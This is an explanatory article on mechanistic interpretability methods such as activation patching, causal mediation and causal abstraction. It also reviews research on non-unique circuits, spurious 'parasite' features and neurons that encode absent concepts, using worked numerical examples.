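The basic experiment is activation patching. It replaces some of the activations (the numbers that neurons pass on) from one run with those from another:

1. Run the network on a first input and record the output.
2. Run it on a second input and save the activations at a chosen place.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite the activations at that place with the saved ones and let the later layers calculate as usual.
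4. Compare the new output with the original one.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar) and, separately, who the main character is (Simba). When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from the second question into the first, the models answered "Simba". Across three models and 32 cases of this kind, copying the selected activations made the model prefer the intermediate answer 28 times, while copying those of 12 random neurons never did.

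Part of the effect of intervening on the 12 neurons is disruption, so we can't conclude from the effect alone that they hold the idea of Simba. Copying in the same neurons' activations from an unrelated question removed about 85% to 92% of a model's preference for the right answer.

The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. In another test, on capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals also changed almost nothing, because these neurons have nearly the same activations for every question. The network needs their constant signal, but that signal doesn't distinguish Paris from other capitals. An auditor who zeroes some neurons and sees a pneumonia score change could wrongly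 conclude that those neurons detect the hospital token. Copying their activations from a film with a different token is a better test.

### Through a neuron or around it

Patching can also serve for causal mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that bypasses it. Suppose $T$ is 1 when a film carries a Mount Sinai token, a neuron $M$ has the same value as $T$, and the pneumonia score is

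$$0.1 + 0.1\,T + 0.2\,M + 0.1\,TM$$

where $T$ stands for every route around the neuron. Patching the neuron gives these scores:

| Film | Neuron's activation copied from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No token | No token | 0.1 |
| No token | Token | 0.3 |
| Token | No token | 0.2 |
| Token | Token | 0.5 |

The token's total effect is 0.4. The indirect effect, through the neuron, is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the direct effect is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The remaining 0.1 appears only when the film and the neuron change together. Copying the "token" activation into a clean film therefore gives an effect of 0.2 for the neuron, while copying the "no token" activation into a film with the token gives 0.3, so the experiment is worth running both ways.

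An experimenter can run a network twice on the same input, changing a neuron's activation in only one of the runs, and compare the output scores. Setting the activation directly also rules out a confounder between the neuron and the score. In a medical study, nobody can observe both a patient's blood pressure after taking a drug and what it would have been without the drug, so analysts have to rely on assumptions.

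But patching only identifies what affects the network's score. If a network recognises collapsed lungs by the chest tubes used to treat them, patching could prove that a neuron that responds to chest tubes raises the predicted risk, but not that the tubes harm lungs.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Mediation analysis measures how much a neuron affects the network's output. Causal abstraction tests whether the whole network works like some simpler algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability.

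Take four inputs, each 0 or 1. The task is to say whether the first pair and the second pair stand in the same relation. For 0, 0, 1, 1 the answer is yes, because both pairs match. For 0, 1, 1, 1 it is no. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and compares the two results. A small network, simplified from an example by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, calculates

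$$a = |x_1 - x_2|, \qquad b = |x_3 - x_4|, \qquad y = |a - b|$$

and answers yes when $y$ is 0. If the network implements the algorithm, $a$ should play the part of the first check. Run the network on 0, 0, 0, 0, where it answers yes, and copy in $a$ from 0, 1, 0, 0. Now $a$ is 1, so $y$ is 1 and the answer is no. Changing the first check to "no match" in the algorithm also turns its answer to no. The two agree for every choice of inputs, so the network scores 100% on interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps on which network and algorithm agree.

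A rival algorithm compares the first bit with the third and the second with the fourth, then compares those results. It gives the same answer as the first algorithm on all 16 inputs, so only patching can distinguish them, not their outputs. If $a$ were the rival's first check, copying it from 1, 1, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 0, 0 should change the answer to no, because the first and third bits of 1, 1, 0, 0 don't match. In the network, $a$ is 0 for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing.

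Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. Distributed alignment search therefore looks for a rotation of a layer's activations that makes one of the new coordinates behave like the algorithm's variable. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation revealed the pair-matching algorithm in a trained network where no grouping of individual neurons had revealed it.

### What the evidence supports and what papers claim

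Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that researchers should match each claim to one of Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests:

| Level | Experiment | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | Predict refusals from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes refusal |
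| Interventional | Replace the activations and count refusals | Changing this layer changes the refusal rate on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, and it will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Find a change that would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt | This change would have worked in this case | The change will work on other prompts |

Patching shows that changing a component is enough to change the output, but not that the component is necessary or that it is the only one whose change would have this effect. Adding a "politeness" direction to a model's activations may make the model more polite, but the same direction may also represent other concepts.

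Joshi and colleagues had language models classify 186 claims from 50 papers to measure how often the wording goes beyond the evidence. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports. In 12.4% the gap was two levels, as when a paper shows that a classifier can read a concept from the activations and then says that the model "encodes" it. The average rate of such mismatches was 64% for papers that look for circuits, the subnetworks responsible for a behaviour, and 35% for applied papers.

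These figures are only a rough measure of wording. The classification counts "encodes" as a counterfactual claim even where researchers use it loosely, and it ignores hedges such as "may". Agreement between the language models was only moderate. A more lenient coding lowers the rate to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking the result as evidence that the findings are wrong.

Their coding also puts the phrase "the circuit" at the counterfactual level, although their text treats uniqueness as a separate requirement. For a fixed network, many counterfactuals are easy to test by rerunning the same prompt with one activation changed. But no number of reruns on one set of neurons can show that a different set would not have done just as well.

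### Too many explanations

When a network is small enough to search completely, researchers can count the explanations that fit it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that do the task perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

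Some of these explanations differ only in where they locate the same gate, which many users won't care about. Explanations that describe different algorithms conflict more seriously. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

Nobody can list every subnetwork of a language model, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found conflicting ones in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They found one subnetwork, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and shared only 96. Each subnetwork completed every sentence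 correctly when all connections outside it were set to zero.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no unique or essential mechanism, but their results suggest that a few connections are central and the rest are interchangeable. Across 20 searches, the subnetworks used 7,382 different connections and had just 11 in common, but those 11 alone achieved over 90% accuracy. Three of them achieved 86.7%. In the full network, removing any one of the three made almost no difference, while removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When the search had to avoid all three, it found good subnetworks only after the team split the task into two sentence patterns. The three together are therefore arguably indispensable, though no single connection is.

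Yavuz's groups contain only 12 neurons each, so all 4,096 subsets can be tested. In the *Lion King* case, four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Sometimes two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true in 3 of the 10 cases where the full group changed the first model's answer, 7 of 8 for the second model and 7 of 10 for the third. It happened mostly when the model initially favored the right answer only slightly. All three models are tiny by current standards, so the proportions may not carry over to larger ones.

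### Gender that seems to control the verb

Another weakness of causal abstraction is that the result depends on how freely a researcher may redefine the network's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if there is no limit on how the variables are redefined, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the name-completion task with language models that could not do the task because their weights were random.

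Most researchers restrict the search to linear maps, but this does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions. Suppose a layer has a gender reading $g$, which is −2 for "the man" and +2 for "the woman". It also has a grammatical number reading $n$, which makes the next verb "is" when negative and "are" when positive. For both phrases $n$ is −1, so the model writes "is" after either one.

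If we instead define the variables as $g + n$ and $g - n$, and copy only the sum from the woman's sentence into the man's, the sum becomes 1 and the difference stays at −1. This gives $g = 0$ and $n = 1$, so the model writes "are". By this test, the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender that way.

The team found such false features in a real language model, Pythia-1b, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They then tested a more plausible feature, the one that people carry from the units to the tens when they add numbers like 27 and 64. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found a direction that seemed to represent this carry, since changing it altered the answer by 10. But deleting the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy on such sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. So although the direction can control the answer, it seems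 hardly necessary for producing it. The test is strong evidence rather than proof, because other parts of the network may have compensated for the deletion.

Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, accept that even a contrived match gives real control over a network, and so count it as an implementation in a minimal sense. They reasonably add that a good explanation should also predict what the network does with new inputs, which a contrived match is unlikely to do. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is prediction or control. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants to steer the output, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on a shortcut in normal use needs to know which route it actually takes.

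### States that no input produces

In the gender example, patching left the gender reading at 0, a value that neither phrase produces. The marginal rule similarly gives a model impossible records as input, but here the impossible combination is inside the network.

*Parasite Features* discusses an earlier version of the problem, described by Makelov and colleagues, in which the second direction is dormant, meaning that it never varies on real inputs but would change the output if it did. Patching along a mixture of a disconnected direction and a dormant one activates a route that the network doesn't normally use. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation isn't wrong just because it uses directions with no downstream effect. Grant and colleagues distinguish between departures from normal states that are harmless and those that trigger hidden behaviour.

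Checking for unusual states would catch some of these errors, but it could miss the gender case because a number reading of 1 is ordinary for a plural subject.

### Concepts that are missing from the image

The absence of a concept can also activate a neuron. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. The simplest mechanism needs two connections, a positive one from some feature that is present and a negative one from the concept. In their example, a network becomes more confident that a dog is an Irish setter when the picture lacks the snout of another breed.

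A shortcut can also depend on the absence of a feature. If a network treats the lack of a Mount Sinai token as a sign of health, a heat map of an X-ray without the token can't highlight it. Hesse and colleagues suggest computing the heat map for one class on images from other classes, where the missing concept may be present and get a negative score. They also search for inputs that minimise a neuron's activation instead of maximising it. They report that ImageNet classifiers use the absence of concepts, and that correcting a biased network works better when these absences are taken into account.

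An engineer who has found the neurons behind a shortcut might try to remove it by silencing them. The results on redundant neurons suggest that silencing one set of token detectors could leave others working. The only way to be sure that the network no longer responds to the token is to swap tokens on new films afterwards. Even that test would not show whether the network uses other clues to the hospital, which most regions of a chest film contain.

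### Settling for less than a full account

Some researchers now put measurable results ahead of a complete explanation. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes his team's move to tasks where they can measure success through experiments on current models. Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere.
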